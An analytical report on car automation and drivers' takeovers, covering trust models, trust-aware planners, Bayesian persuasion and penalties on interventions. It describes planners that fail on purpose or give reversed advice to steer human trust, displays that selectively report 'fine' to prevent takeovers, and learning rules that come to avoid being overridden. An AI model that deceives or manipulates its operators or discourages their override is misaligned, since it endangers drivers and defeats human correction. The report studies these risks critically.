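The second reading of the theorem also shows how a Nash equilibrium can fall short of what is best for a team. At v = 3.5 and p = 0.5, the cost of staying is 3.5. It rises to 3.75 if only the human tries to change this, and to 4.5 if only the automation does. Neither gains by acting alone, so staying is a Nash equilibrium. But if both acted together, the cost would fall to 3. A driver waiting for a takeover request and a car waiting for the driver to act could get stuck this way.

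Banik and Hovakimyan test their rule on a simulated car that must stay in the middle of a straight lane at 15 metres per second, with p = 0.6. The switching costs also make h / (h + a) two-thirds, so this test falls in the range where the printed rule can give the wrong choice. The paper does not list the values v took during the test, which are needed to tell whether it did.

Their measure is an upper bound on cost that holds for any starting position of a given size. Compared with leaving the automation in control throughout, the switching rule reduces this bound by 18.65%. But leaving the human in control throughout reduces it by 17.64%, so switching adds only about one percentage point. The simulated human does better than the automation because the researchers gave it a steering rule that corrects errors more strongly. The result is a check on the mathematics, not evidence about whether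 people or automation keep to a lane better.

### What the models take for granted

Both kinds of model assume that the driver's goals are available to the software. Researchers can't measure a driver's cost weights, Q and R, directly, so they have to infer them from steering, and different goals can produce the same steering. Kumar and Reddy (2026) demonstrate this in *Solution Sets for Inverse Infinite-Horizon Linear-Quadratic Descriptor Differential Games* with a simulated human and automation that steer together. They chose the cost weights, calculated the resulting steering, and tried to recover the weights from the steering alone.

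The human's true ratio of lane-error weight to effort weight was 0.5. The ratio was 0.19 in one set of recovered weights and 0.32 in another, found under stricter conditions. Both sets explain the observed steering perfectly. The first set also allows a second Nash equilibrium, in which the two players steer differently, so software using those weights could predict behaviour the driver never shows. Other driving games have the same ambiguity. *Empirically Calibrated Differential Games for Simulating Driver Interactions* (2026), which models drivers of different cars, notes that the equilibrium a computer finds can depend on its starting guess.

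A model that closely fits a driver's past steering has not necessarily found the driver's goals, and this matters when conditions change. Shehmar and colleagues estimated their drivers' weights from manual driving, then used them to predict how the drivers would steer alongside automation.

The model of the car also has to be right. In Kumar and Reddy's simulation the steering responded instantly, but when they assumed it responded with a lag, the weights they recovered could not reproduce the observed steering at all, because the method attributed a property of the steering to the driver's preferences.

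Errors in the driver model are most harmful when the automation relies on the driver for much of the correction. In the one-step example, the automation that leads corrects 0.6 units and relies on the driver to correct another 1.2. If the driver is looking at a phone and does nothing, the car stays 2.4 units off its path. Automation designed to work without the driver's help would have corrected 1.5 units and left an error of 1.5. Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their formula for the driver's reaction leaves out individual preferences.

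The model also assumes that the driver and the software share an objective, but they may not. A driver who is late may accept risks that the software's cost function rules out, and that function may penalize every interruption to automated driving, even when the driver does not mind it. *Flip Co-op* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025), an earlier version of the same model, treats p as the strength of the human's intention to take over, and suggests that p falls below 1 because the human and the automation have different goals. In *Flip-Team*, p describes how reliably the override works. The equations are the same, but the remedies differ. A carmaker can improve a steering wheel that responds slowly, but a driver who disagrees with the car may have a good reason.

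*Flip Co-op* also includes a version where the two parties have different goals. To keep the game solvable, it requires them to agree on v whenever the human is driving. They can disagree about the penalty for switching, but not about how much better or worse the automation's driving would be. A driver with the wrong idea of the automation's abilities misjudges that difference.

All of these models assume that the players know who is in control, what the car is doing and what each option will cost. A driver with mode confusion may be wrong about all three. Suppose the true v is 6, so that the team's best choice is an agreed handoff at a cost of 3, but the driver believes that v is 1. The automation, following the model, requests a takeover. The driver ignores the request because staying seems to cost 1 and switching 3. The automation keeps driving, and the cost is 7. Recalculating the equilibrium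 would not help, because the driver is already making the best choice for the situation they think they are in. The software would need to estimate what the driver believes and how its own actions might change that belief, which the methods in the next section try to do.

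## How can automation plan around what a driver believes?

Researchers have already built automation that shapes people's beliefs in this way, but they have tested it on people far more often with robots and decision aids than with cars.

### Planning with a hidden state

The usual method is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a way of planning when something important is hidden. A car's sensors can measure its speed and the distance to the roadworks, but they can't measure the driver's trust directly. To set up a POMDP, an engineer has to specify:

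- the actions open to the software, such as sending an advisory, changing the display or taking another road
- how each action and its outcome are likely to change the driver's trust
- how likely the driver is to take over at each level of trust
- a reward that scores the outcomes

The software keeps a probability for each level of trust and revises it whenever the driver does something. Suppose that drivers with high trust leave the automation on through roadworks 90% of the time, and drivers with low trust 40% of the time. The software starts out thinking that either is equally likely. If the driver takes over, the probability of high trust becomes

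(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

The software then plans several steps ahead. For each action, it works out how trust would probably change, what the driver would do, and how much reward would follow. It takes the first action of the best sequence, observes the driver's response, and calculates again. An action with a poor immediate reward can still be best if it reveals how much the driver trusts the car, or changes that trust in a useful way.

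### How trust rises and falls

A planner needs a rule for how experience changes trust. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, use a simple one:

trust = α / (α + β)

Here α represents good experiences with the machine and β represents bad ones. Each success adds a fixed weight to α, and each failure adds a different weight to β. The model represents trust as a Beta distribution over values between 0 and 1, and the formula gives its mean. For most people in the data, failures had more weight than successes.

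Suppose a driver starts with α = 8 and β = 2, each success has a weight of 1, and each failure has a weight of 5.

| Event | α | β | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 2 | 0.80 |
| One failure | 8 | 7 | 0.53 |
| 5 successes | 13 | 7 | 0.65 |
| 5 more successes | 18 | 7 | 0.72 |
| 10 more successes | 28 | 7 | 0.80 |
| Another failure | 28 | 12 | 0.70 |

After one failure, it takes 20 successes to restore the driver's trust. The second failure lowers trust by only 0.10, compared with 0.27 for the first, because the driver has more experience with the automation by then.

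With enough experience, trust settles at a level that depends on the machine's reliability r:

long-run trust = r × success weight / (r × success weight + (1 − r) × failure weight)

With the weights above, a machine that succeeds 90% of the time ends up with a trust of 0.64, and one that succeeds 99% of the time ends up with 0.95. Long-run trust equals reliability only if the two weights are the same. A driver who notices every success and failure but counts failures more heavily will therefore trust the car too little, however long they own it.

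Drivers don't notice all of them. The model also represents trust as a single number, so a success on an empty motorway counts as much as a success at roadworks. If the driver in the table had 200 easy successes after the last failure, trust would rise to 0.95 even though the driver had learned nothing about roadworks.

Anyone who uses the model should check whether α or β stands for positive experience, because the papers differ. Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, describe α as negative experience and β as positive. Their printed update rule also adds the success weight to α when the performance variable is 0, although elsewhere in the paper 1 marks a correct recommendation. This must be a slip, because in their model people become more likely to follow the robot's advice as α / (α + β) rises. Software that followed the printed rule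 would raise its estimate of trust after every failure. *TIP* (2023), which extends the model to trust that passes between people, and *ToP-ToM* (Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi, 2023) both count positive experience in α.

Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who worked with simulated drones for 100 trials and rated their trust after each one. They gave the model the ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth rating after that. Its typical error in predicting trust was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models restricted to the same kind of data. It predicted poorly for some participants, whose trust fluctuated widely or stayed near zero whatever the drones did. Drivers' trust would be harder to predict, since drivers see few clear failures and are unlikely to rate their trust every few minutes.

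### Building trust, and lowering it on purpose

In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018) built a POMDP planner for a robot arm that works with a human partner to clear three bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever the robot reaches for an object, the person can let it continue or pick up the object instead, much as a driver decides whether to take over.

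| Outcome | Bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the model, people follow a less abrupt version of the earlier rule for taking over. If b is the probability the person assigns to the robot succeeding with the glass, letting it try has an expected reward of 3b − 9(1 − b). When b = 0.75, the expected reward is zero and the person steps in half the time. The chance of stepping in is 14% when b = 0.9 and 95% when b = 0.5. Trust affects the choice by raising or lowering b.

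The researchers fitted the model to data from 222 people who watched videos of the robot online. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and high trust fell further. The model with trust predicted people's choices only slightly better than one without it (log-likelihoods of −153.37 and −156.40), even though it had more parameters.

They then compared the trust-aware planner with one that ignored trust, in an online experiment with 201 people and a laboratory experiment with 20 people and a real robot. The planner that ignored trust went for the glass first, because it was worth the most. The trust-aware planner started with the bottles and left the glass until last. Online, this reduced interventions by 54% for the can and 31% for the glass. In the laboratory, nobody stepped in for the can, and interventions for the glass fell by 71%. Teams with the trust-aware planner earned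 significantly more in both experiments.

Average trust did not differ significantly between the two planners. The improvement probably came from the order of the tasks, because people had already seen the robot succeed several times before it reached for the glass. The robot never failed in these experiments, so every intervention was unnecessary. The results show that a machine can reduce interventions by choosing what to do first, but not whether people would still step in when they should.

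Chen and colleagues simulated that case with a robot that failed with the glass nine times in ten and could fail on purpose with any object. Letting it try the glass was now worth 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 on average, so the person ought to step in. The planner had the robot reach for the can first to test whether the person would intervene. If the person did not, the planner inferred that trust was high and had the robot fail with the bottles on purpose. When the robot later reached for the glass, the person was likely to step in.

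Another version of the planner maximised trust instead of the team's reward. Over 10,000 simulated runs, it earned an average reward of −1.65, while the reward-maximising planner averaged −1.36. Maximising trust alone can therefore harm the team. Guo and colleagues describe this as a finding from Chen's study of people, but it comes from simulated people whose behaviour the researchers modelled on the online data.

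The deliberate failures also depended on a change to the rewards. Chen and colleagues had cut the reward for a bottle from 1 to 0.3, so failing with all three lost at most 0.9 in reward. Failing is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass (0.9 / 7.8 ≈ 0.12). At the original reward, the increase would have to be at least 38 points.

A car should not make mistakes on purpose to keep its driver alert, and there are better ways to lower trust. Unlike Chen's robot arm, which could not talk, a car can tell its driver that it can't handle the roadworks ahead. Planners can also learn to exploit low trust, as in simulations by Guo and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues, where a robot told distrustful partners to do the opposite of what its plan required.

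### Choosing a route by trust

*Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2021) applied nearly the same model to a car and its own driver. The planner chose between routes on which the car would meet a pedestrian, an obstacle and an oncoming lorry. For each incident, it predicted whether the driver would take over.

The model is based on an online study in which 100 people watched driving videos and said whether they would take over. Trust tended to rise when people left the car in control, and to stay level or fall when they took over. Distrust can therefore sustain itself, because a driver who always takes over at roadworks never sees whether the car could have handled them. In the Beta model, the 20 successes needed to restore trust might never happen.

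Twenty-two people then rode in a simulator, 11 on each of two routes. The trust-based route began with the lorry, the easiest incident, and ended with the pedestrian, the hardest. The other route reversed the order. People on the trust-based route took over less often, generally reported higher trust, and scored significantly higher on the planner's reward.

The reward was 1 to 3 points for each incident the automation handled and zero for manual driving. Since the automation never failed, a takeover at an incident could only lower the score. The experiment is evidence that the order of events affects how often drivers take over, but it doesn't show that the trust-based route was safer. In principle, the planner could also encourage takeovers, because the reward for hitting a pedestrian was −9. A car that was bad at avoiding pedestrians would score better if its driver took over near them,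 but the researchers did not test that case.

The other route, which had the pedestrian first, was also a weak comparison. Both routes had the same incidents and the reward did not depend on distance, so a planner that ignored trust would calculate the same expected total reward for each. It could as easily have chosen the trust-based route.

### Can a car estimate the driver's state during a drive?

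Sheng and colleagues computed their routes in advance. To adapt during a drive, a car would have to keep estimating the driver's trust. Jeevanandam and Jain (2026), in *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, tried this with 20 people in a simulated Level 3 car. Their software estimated trust, perceived risk and workload from whether the automation was on and from occasional ratings that participants gave while stopped at junctions.

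Most earlier estimators give a probability for each level of trust, which requires knowing how noisy the evidence is. Jeevanandam and Jain instead set limits on how large the errors could be and calculated every combination of trust, risk and workload that fitted the evidence within those limits. This gives a range of possible values without probabilities. The software used these ranges to predict whether each person would be using the automation 15 to 60 seconds later. It predicted this better than a standard probabilistic method, especially at longer times.

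The software did not act on its estimates, so the experiment doesn't show whether such estimates would improve takeovers. The researchers suggest, for example, that the car could request a takeover earlier when a driver trusts it more than its reliability warrants. They also cite work by Hu and colleagues in which software estimated trust in Level 2 and Level 3 driving from attention, interventions, reported risk and progress on another task. They count it among the designs that improved performance or safety.

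### Changing how much a display reveals

Software can also influence trust by showing more or less of the evidence behind its advice. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon and colleagues, 2020) tested this in an online game. Participants searched buildings that might contain gunmen and chose light or heavy armour for each one. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 in heavy armour, but meeting gunmen in light armour added another 20 seconds. A robot looked into each building first and recommended which armour to wear, and it was right 70% of the time.

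The choice of armour has the same structure as the rule for taking over. Heavy armour takes 4 extra seconds and prevents a loss of 20, so it is worth wearing if the chance of gunmen is at least 4 / 20 = 0.2, the same threshold as in the earlier examples. Because half the buildings contained gunmen, the chance was still 0.3 when the robot recommended light armour. Blindly following that recommendation was therefore a mistake, since it would take an average of 9 seconds per building, compared with 7 for wearing heavy armour instead.

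The display had three levels of detail. The lowest gave only the robot's finding and recommendation. The middle one added a bar showing how much danger the robot had sensed, and the highest added seven thermal images that people could judge for themselves. In most conditions, the highest level was the most likely to turn high trust into low trust, because it let people see when the advice was wrong.

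The researchers used data from 196 people to build a POMDP with two hidden states, trust and workload. The software inferred trust from whether people followed the robot's advice and workload from how long they took to respond. It then chose how much detail to show for each building. When the robot recommended light armour and the person probably trusted it, the software tended to show more detail, to discourage blind agreement. When the robot recommended heavy armour, following the advice did little harm even if it was wrong, so the software tried to increase trust.

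In two further experiments, with 197 people in total, the adaptive displays fell between the highest and lowest fixed levels of detail on both accuracy and speed. The highest fixed level produced the best decisions and the slowest responses. With one adaptive version, people made better decisions than with the middle fixed level, but took longer. Designers could choose a balance by changing the weight given to accuracy, but adapting the display did not remove the trade-off between accuracy and speed.

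That trade-off could be a problem in a car. In the fitted model, the average response took 0.7 seconds under low workload and 3.0 seconds under high workload. If a detailed display delayed a driver by a similar 2.3 seconds, it would use up about a third of a seven-second time budget. A car could show the detail well before the takeover request, when the driver has time to read it.

The model's measure of trust is also hard to distinguish from reliance. People rejected the advice 99.7% of the time in the low-trust state and followed it 97.9% of the time in the high-trust state. The software gave each new participant an 87% probability of high trust, which a single rejection would reduce to about 13%. The estimate therefore mostly reflected whether the person had just followed the advice, although people can reject advice for reasons other than distrust.

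To simplify the planning, Akash and colleagues also assumed that the software would know the person's trust and workload after its next action. A planner built on this assumption never acts just to learn how much someone trusts it, whereas Chen's robot did when it reached for the can.

### Persuading a driver who knows the rule

In Bayesian persuasion, a sender influences someone by deciding in advance how it will report what it knows. Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced the theory to economics in 2011. *Trust-Aware Embodied Bayesian Persuasion for Mixed-Autonomy* (Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong, 2025) illustrates it with a prosecutor and a judge. The judge initially puts the chance that the defendant is guilty at 30%, and convicts if that chance rises to at least 50%. The prosecutor designs the investigation and must report its result honestly. If the investigation is always accurate, 30% of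 defendants are convicted. If it implicates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, 60% are convicted, even though the judge knows how it works.

The same method can reduce takeovers. In the earlier example, a takeover costs 1, an unhandled failure costs 5, and the driver's threshold is 0.2. Suppose the automation will fail in 30% of cases, which the software can identify but the driver can't. Without any information from the software, the driver's estimated chance of failure stays at 0.3, above the threshold, so the driver takes over every time, at a cost of 1. If the software always reports truthfully whether the automation will fail, the driver takes over in only 30% of cases, at an average cost of 0.3.

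Now suppose the designer wants as few takeovers as possible. The software reports "fine" in every safe case and also in a fraction x of the failing ones. After a "fine", the driver's estimate of the chance of failure is

0.3x / (0.7 + 0.3x)

The designer can increase x until this reaches 0.2, which happens at x ≈ 0.58. (The earlier rule had the driver taking over at exactly 0.2. This example assumes that the driver does nothing when the two choices are equally good. Otherwise, x would have to be very slightly lower.)

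| Reporting rule | Cases with a takeover | Cases with an unhandled failure | Driver's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |
| Full disclosure | 30% | 0% | 0.3 |
| Fewest takeovers | 12.5% | 17.5% | 1.0 |

The driver hears "fine" in 87.5% of cases, and a fifth of those end in failure. The designer has reduced takeovers from 100% to 12.5%, but the driver's expected loss is 0.875 × 0.2 × 5 + 0.125 × 1 = 1.0, the same as with no information.

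When the software reports "fine", the chance of failure is 20%, and the driver believes exactly that. The software harms the driver by withholding information it has about the particular case, so checking whether drivers' beliefs are accurate on average would not detect the harm. If the software minimised the driver's losses instead, it would always report the truth.

If the automation failed in only 5% of cases, the driver's estimate would already be below the threshold, so the software could avoid all takeovers by saying nothing. The driver's expected loss would be 0.25, compared with 0.05 under full disclosure. Real failures are rarer still, which makes silence a more realistic way to discourage takeovers than a clever reporting rule.

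### What the result depends on

The theory assumes that the driver knows the reporting rule, that the software follows it, and that the driver updates their belief correctly, but none of this is guaranteed in a car.

Drivers often don't know the rules their cars follow. Ford's manual, for example, did not mention that BlueCruise may not slow down for a stationary vehicle at motorway speeds. If a driver believes every "fine" report, the designer in the example can have the software report "fine" every time. The driver then never takes over, and their expected loss rises to 1.5, worse than with no display.

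The rule is hard to keep because the designer always has a reason to break it. Once the software has detected a coming failure, reporting "fine" avoids a takeover that a warning would cause. If drivers suspect that the software always reports "fine" in these cases, they learn nothing from the message and go back to taking over every time. Fixed, published software could make the commitment believable, but an update could suddenly change the rule.

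Drivers may also give the message too little weight. Peng and colleagues represent this with a trust parameter θ between 0 and 1:

new belief = (1 − θ) × old belief + θ × correctly updated belief

With θ = 1, the driver updates fully, as in the example above. With θ = 0.5, a "fine" report that would lower the driver's estimate to 0.2 under full updating lowers it only to 0.25, so the driver still takes over. To prevent this takeover, the software has to report "fine" less often when the automation is failing, in only 26% of such cases. Takeovers then rise to 22%, and the driver's expected cost falls from 1.0 to 0.61.

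Some scepticism therefore protects the driver, provided the software accounts for it. But if the driver is too sceptical, with θ below one-third, even a perfectly reliable "fine" leaves the estimate above 0.2, so the driver takes over every time and the cost returns to 1.0. Peng and colleagues prove that such a minimum level of trust exists in general.

### Tests on other road users

Published work on persuasive driving mainly concerns other road users. *Bayesian Persuasive Driving* (Peng and Tomizuka, 2018) describes an automated car that uses its movements to influence a nearby driver's belief about how cautious the car is. The method was tested only in computer simulations. *Pride and Prejudice* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) models how drivers signal their intentions to each other when changing lanes. The model predicted forced lane changes in recorded traffic with up to 20% less error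 than a version without communication. Its measures of communication also correlated with questionnaire answers from people in a driving simulator.

Peng, Driggs-Campbell and Dong apply persuasion to a junction where an automated car and a human driver arrive at the same time. The automated car can nudge forward to suggest that it is about to go. It always nudges when it plans to go and, by their formula, also nudges in about 22% of the cases when it plans to stop. The nudge is meant to make the other driver more cautious, the opposite of the aim in the takeover example. They call the method "non-strategic" because the car follows a rule that is fixed in advance and known to the other driver. The method is still strategic in the sense used here, because the software chooses its signals by predicting how the driver will respond.

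The human drivers in the simulation had a trust level of 0.6. When the software used that value, 38% of them behaved cautiously and there were no collisions. When it used a value of 1 instead, its nudges were too small to persuade them, but the car went ahead as if they had worked, and 20% of the encounters ended in a collision. A car that never nudged had no collisions because it always gave way, though this sometimes caused severe congestion. The simulated drivers followed the researchers' equations exactly, so the results don't show how real people would respond to a nudge.

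A search of research preprints found no experiment that tried Bayesian persuasion on a vehicle's own driver, though one may exist elsewhere. The route experiment by Sheng and colleagues comes closest, but it changed what drivers experienced and involved no selective reporting. It is unknown whether drivers could work out a display's reporting rule from ordinary use, when most of its messages are never tested.

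## Can automation come to discourage takeovers it should allow?

The designer in the persuasion example wanted as few takeovers as possible. A much milder preference can have a similar effect, even if nobody means to keep drivers from taking over.

Suppose the software decides when to request a takeover by the driver's rule, q × L ≥ c, but its objective adds a penalty k for each takeover. It then makes a request only when

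q × L ≥ c + k, or equivalently q ≥ (c + k) / L.

With c = 1, L = 5 and k = 1, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.4. If the software estimates the chance of failure at 0.3, its calculation gives a loss of 2 for a request and an expected loss of 1.5 for silence, so it makes no request. For the driver, a request would have meant a loss of only 1, less than the 1.5 expected from silence. The same happens whenever the software estimates the chance of failure at between 0.2 and 0.4.

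In the earlier example of a car nearing roadworks, the request would come after eight seconds instead of four. If the automation fails at six seconds, the penalty will have caused a silent failure. A realistic L would be much larger, which lowers both thresholds but leaves their ratio unchanged. Whenever k equals c, the software waits until the probability of failure is twice the level at which it should request a takeover.

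Failing to request a takeover matters most at Level 3, where the driver may be looking away. At Level 2, a penalty on takeovers could also lead the automation to discourage them by stiffening the steering wheel or showing a more reassuring display.

### Where a penalty could come from

Comfort targets are one possible reason automation might come to discourage takeovers it should allow, since passengers dislike sudden braking and interruptions. Uber tracked how many miles its test fleet drove between human interventions and between "bad experiences" such as harsh braking, according to International Business Times UK's *Leaked documents reveal how often self-driving Ubers need human intervention*.

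Uber's software also deliberately delayed hard braking in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. According to the NTSB, the software suppressed braking for one second whenever it detected an emergency, such as a need to brake harder than 7 m/s². IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* says that engineers added this pause to avoid extreme manoeuvres after false alarms, and that the car handed control to its operator too late. The pause delayed the car's own braking rather than discouraging takeovers, so it is only a parallel to k.

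A Tesla setting is closer to the driver's role. Autobody News' *Tesla Receives Special Order from NHTSA Regarding Autopilot Probe* quotes a letter in which NHTSA says the setting let people use Autopilot for extended periods without being prompted to apply force to the wheel. The quoted passage gives no motive for the setting. Neither case shows a comfort target holding back takeover requests in a production car.

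There is better evidence that companies have measured quality by counting interventions. California has required companies testing automated cars to report disengagements, which occur when the automation switches off or the test driver takes over. Before the Tempe crash, Uber was struggling to meet its internal target of 13 miles per intervention in Arizona, 12 News reported, citing the New York Times. Waymo told the Times that its cars had averaged about 5,600 miles per intervention in California.

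Safe Autonomy (2020), a blog on the safety of automated vehicles, argues that such takeover counts penalise companies whose test drivers take over at the first sign of trouble. Suppose drivers take over 50 times in 10,000 miles, and 10 of those takeovers are necessary. The company then tells them to let borderline cases go. Over the same distance, they now take over 10 times, including 8 of the 10 necessary takeovers, and miss the other 2. The score improves from 200 to 1,000 miles per takeover, although the software is the same and the testing is more dangerous.

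Companies can also improve the count by choosing easier roads. Kyle Vogt, then chief technology officer of the self-driving company Cruise, criticized this in a post covered by Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken*. He added that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over as a courtesy to other road users, or out of caution when the car could have handled the situation.

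The public reports rarely separate these cases. The US Department of Transportation's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) found that human drivers initiated an average of 86% of the disengagements in California's 2022 and 2023 reports, some of them purely out of caution. Only 4% of the reports gave a distinct description of what happened.

California is now replacing these counts with reports of system failures that affect the driving. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* justifies the change as a way to avoid over-reporting routine, harmless deactivations, and does not mention the incentive to hold back from taking over. That incentive is plausible, but Safe Autonomy's examples are hypothetical, and Uber's target doesn't show that anyone told its drivers to wait.

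### Steering that makes an override harder

The clearest example in cars that people can buy is the steering in Tesla's Autopilot. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) compared Autopilot with other Level 2 systems. Autopilot resisted the driver's attempt to turn the wheel and, as described earlier, switched off its automated steering when the driver steered. NHTSA concluded that Tesla's design "can discourage drivers' involvement in the driving task".

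IIHS's *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road* says that several systems besides Tesla's resist drivers' steering adjustments. Mueller and colleagues note that some systems stay on while the driver steers but push back so hard that owners complain of the car "fighting" them.

Their survey gives some evidence that design affects drivers' willingness to step in. Owners whose lane centring stayed on while they steered were 26% to 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side of the lane, depending on the traffic scene. The researchers adjusted for what owners said they would do without automation, so the difference is less likely to arise from cautious people buying different cars. But these were stated intentions, and the survey did not measure the effect of steering resistance.

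NHTSA's crash data show that many drivers did not step in when they could have. In 59 of 109 frontal crashes with enough data, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact. In a set of 135 incidents, 78% of drivers either did not steer or began to steer less than a second before impact. Inattention alone could explain this, and the data can't separate its effect from that of a stiff steering wheel.

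### Software that learns from being overridden

A penalty for takeovers can also arise without anyone writing it into the objective. In reinforcement learning, software tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and learns to favour the actions that earn more. If a car's software earned reward for automated progress and lost it whenever the driver took over, some learning rules would penalise takeovers just as if an engineer had set k.

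Whether automation learns to discourage takeovers may depend on its learning rule. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) studied software whose chosen action may be replaced by another, as happens when a supervisor steps in. Several common learning rules aim at the same behaviour when nobody intervenes, but lead to different behaviour when somebody does. Rules that directly maximise the reward received adapt to overrides, and may therefore favour behaviour that avoids overrides that reduce the reward. Others, including the widely used Q-learning, ignore overrides and learn the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever intervened.

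Software that disregards its supervisor can be safer than software that takes the supervisor into account. It keeps attempting whatever its objective favours, so if the objective is faulty, the supervisor can see the fault. Langlois and Everitt also give the example of a person who stops an automated car from leaving the road during training. The software should not learn to depend on that rescue if nobody will be there to provide it later. However, the same rules also make software disregard changes it should take into account, such as damage to its own machinery.

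An engineer who picks a learning rule for its speed or convenience is therefore also making a safety decision. The proofs cover small problems, far simpler than driving, in which the software can store a separate value for every combination of situation and action. A search found no carmaker describing training that penalises drivers' interventions, so such training remains a possible but undocumented source of k.

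### Why rewarding trust is not enough

An early simulation by Guo and colleagues shows that a planner can misuse its model of a person even with no penalty on interventions. In a reconnaissance task, a robot and a person searched 15 sites. At each site, the robot advised the person whether to wear protective gear, a choice with the same trade-off between time and safety as in the earlier armour game.

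The researchers compared two assumptions about how people who distrust the robot respond to its advice. Under the first, people ignored the advice and used their own judgement, and the planner advised them honestly. Under the second, people did the opposite of what they were advised, so the planner recommended the opposite of the intended action. Deep distrust was then as useful for planning as deep trust, because both made the person predictable. When trust was near the middle, the planner sometimes gave bad advice to lower it, since a failure changed trust twice as much as a success.

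As a remedy, the researchers added a bonus whenever the robot's action increased trust:

total reward = task reward + bonus for a gain in trust

The bonus shrank from about 30 points at the first site to 0.04 at the last. Wearing gear needlessly lowered the score by 44 points compared with going without. The bonus made the planner's advice honest in most situations, but the reversed advice returned at the final site, where the bonus was almost zero.

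The table shows average scores from 10,000 simulated missions for a planner that expected distrustful people to do the opposite. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Starting trust | What distrustful people really did | Score without bonus | Score with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | The opposite | −798 | −801 |
| 0.67 | Used their own judgement | −716 | −698 |
| 0.33 | The opposite | −768 | −833 |
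| 0.33 | Used their own judgement | −809 | −763 |

The bonus barely worsened the score when trust started high. It made the score about 8% worse when trust started low and people did the opposite of what the planner advised. When the planner wrongly assumed people would do the opposite, the bonus improved the score, because it stopped the planner from giving them reversed advice. The simulation had no human participants, so it can't show which assumption about people is closer to the truth.

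A reward for gaining trust also differs from a reward for calibrated belief. A falsely reassuring message, like the roadworks display described earlier, can raise trust and earn the bonus while preventing a takeover that should happen. A reward for calibration would penalise that message and would reward the software for lowering trust that was too high. It would have to use the chance of failure in the current situation, because drivers can be right on average and still be worse off, as in the persuasion example.

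A trust bonus can even act as a takeover penalty. In Guo and colleagues' simulation, trust rose when the robot's advice matched what the person then found. Suppose a car earns a bonus b whenever events bear out its choice to request a takeover or stay silent. A request earns the bonus with probability q, and silence earns it with probability 1 − q. The score is then highest if the software requests a takeover only when

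q ≥ (c + b) / (L + 2b).

With b = 1, the threshold rises from 0.2 to 0.29. Warnings about unlikely but serious failures usually turn out to be false alarms, so software that avoids false alarms to protect trust will leave out some warnings that drivers need.

### Takeovers that cause crashes

A needless takeover can also be dangerous. In October 2018, a Waymo test car was travelling at about 21 mph in Mountain View, California, when a car on its left began to move into its lane. The test driver took control and steered right, into the path of an overtaking motorcyclist, who was injured. Waymo (2018) wrote in its official collision report that the driver took over "out of an abundance of caution".

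Waymo's *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018) says that the automation was tracking both the car and the motorcycle. In the company's simulation, the automation slowed down, moved slightly within its lane and avoided the collision. Waymo had an obvious interest in that finding, and the post gives no data that others could use to check it. Still, sensors facing every direction could well have detected a motorcycle that a driver watching the car on the left had missed.

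Some takeovers are accidental. NHTSA identified 55 crashes in which the driver seemed to have switched off Autopilot's steering without meaning to, while the speed control stayed on. In 43 of them, the crash came less than five seconds later. Requiring more force on the wheel to switch off the steering might have prevented some of these crashes, but it would also have made deliberate overrides harder.

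*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) studies a more general version of the Waymo problem. An AI assistant can act, stop, or wait for a person to decide, and both want the same outcome. In an earlier version of this game, the person knew everything the assistant knew, so the assistant never had a reason not to defer. The paper proves that when each knows something the other doesn't, the best joint plan can have the assistant sometimes act without deferring, even if the person is perfectly rational. Giving the person more information can also make the assistant defer less often, because it can become worthwhile for the two to divide the decisions differently.

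This does not justify letting a car refuse its driver. The game consists of a single decision and assumes that asking the person has no downside and that the assistant's objective is exactly the person's. A car with a takeover penalty has a different objective from its driver's, so the last assumption does not hold. In the same theory, an assistant that can pass on everything it has observed does not need to overrule the person, because there is a best plan in which it always defers. A car can't describe a whole traffic scene in the second before a swerve, but it can show a motorcycle on a display or sound a warning on the side where the motorcycle is.

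### When discouraging a takeover is justified

The danger of taking over belongs in the original rule. If a takeover has a probability t of ending as badly as an unhandled failure, its cost is c + t × L, and the driver should take over when

q ≥ c / L + t.

A penalty of k = 1 has the same effect as t = 0.2. A designer who defends that penalty on safety grounds is claiming that one takeover in five ends as badly as an unhandled failure. If the real figure is one in a hundred, the threshold should be 0.21, and the rest of the increase to 0.4 serves some aim other than safety. The penalty is justified only to the extent that it matches a measured harm to people in or around the car.

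It is hard to judge a fall in takeovers without knowing which ones stopped. Suppose a software update cuts takeovers from 100 to 60. Ignoring the danger of the takeovers themselves, assume that each of the 40 that no longer happen brings a benefit of 1, and that each of those that was needed also causes a harm of 5. The update then helps drivers only if fewer than 8 of the 40 were needed. If an unhandled failure is instead 1,000 times as bad as a takeover, the update is harmful if even one of the 40 was needed.

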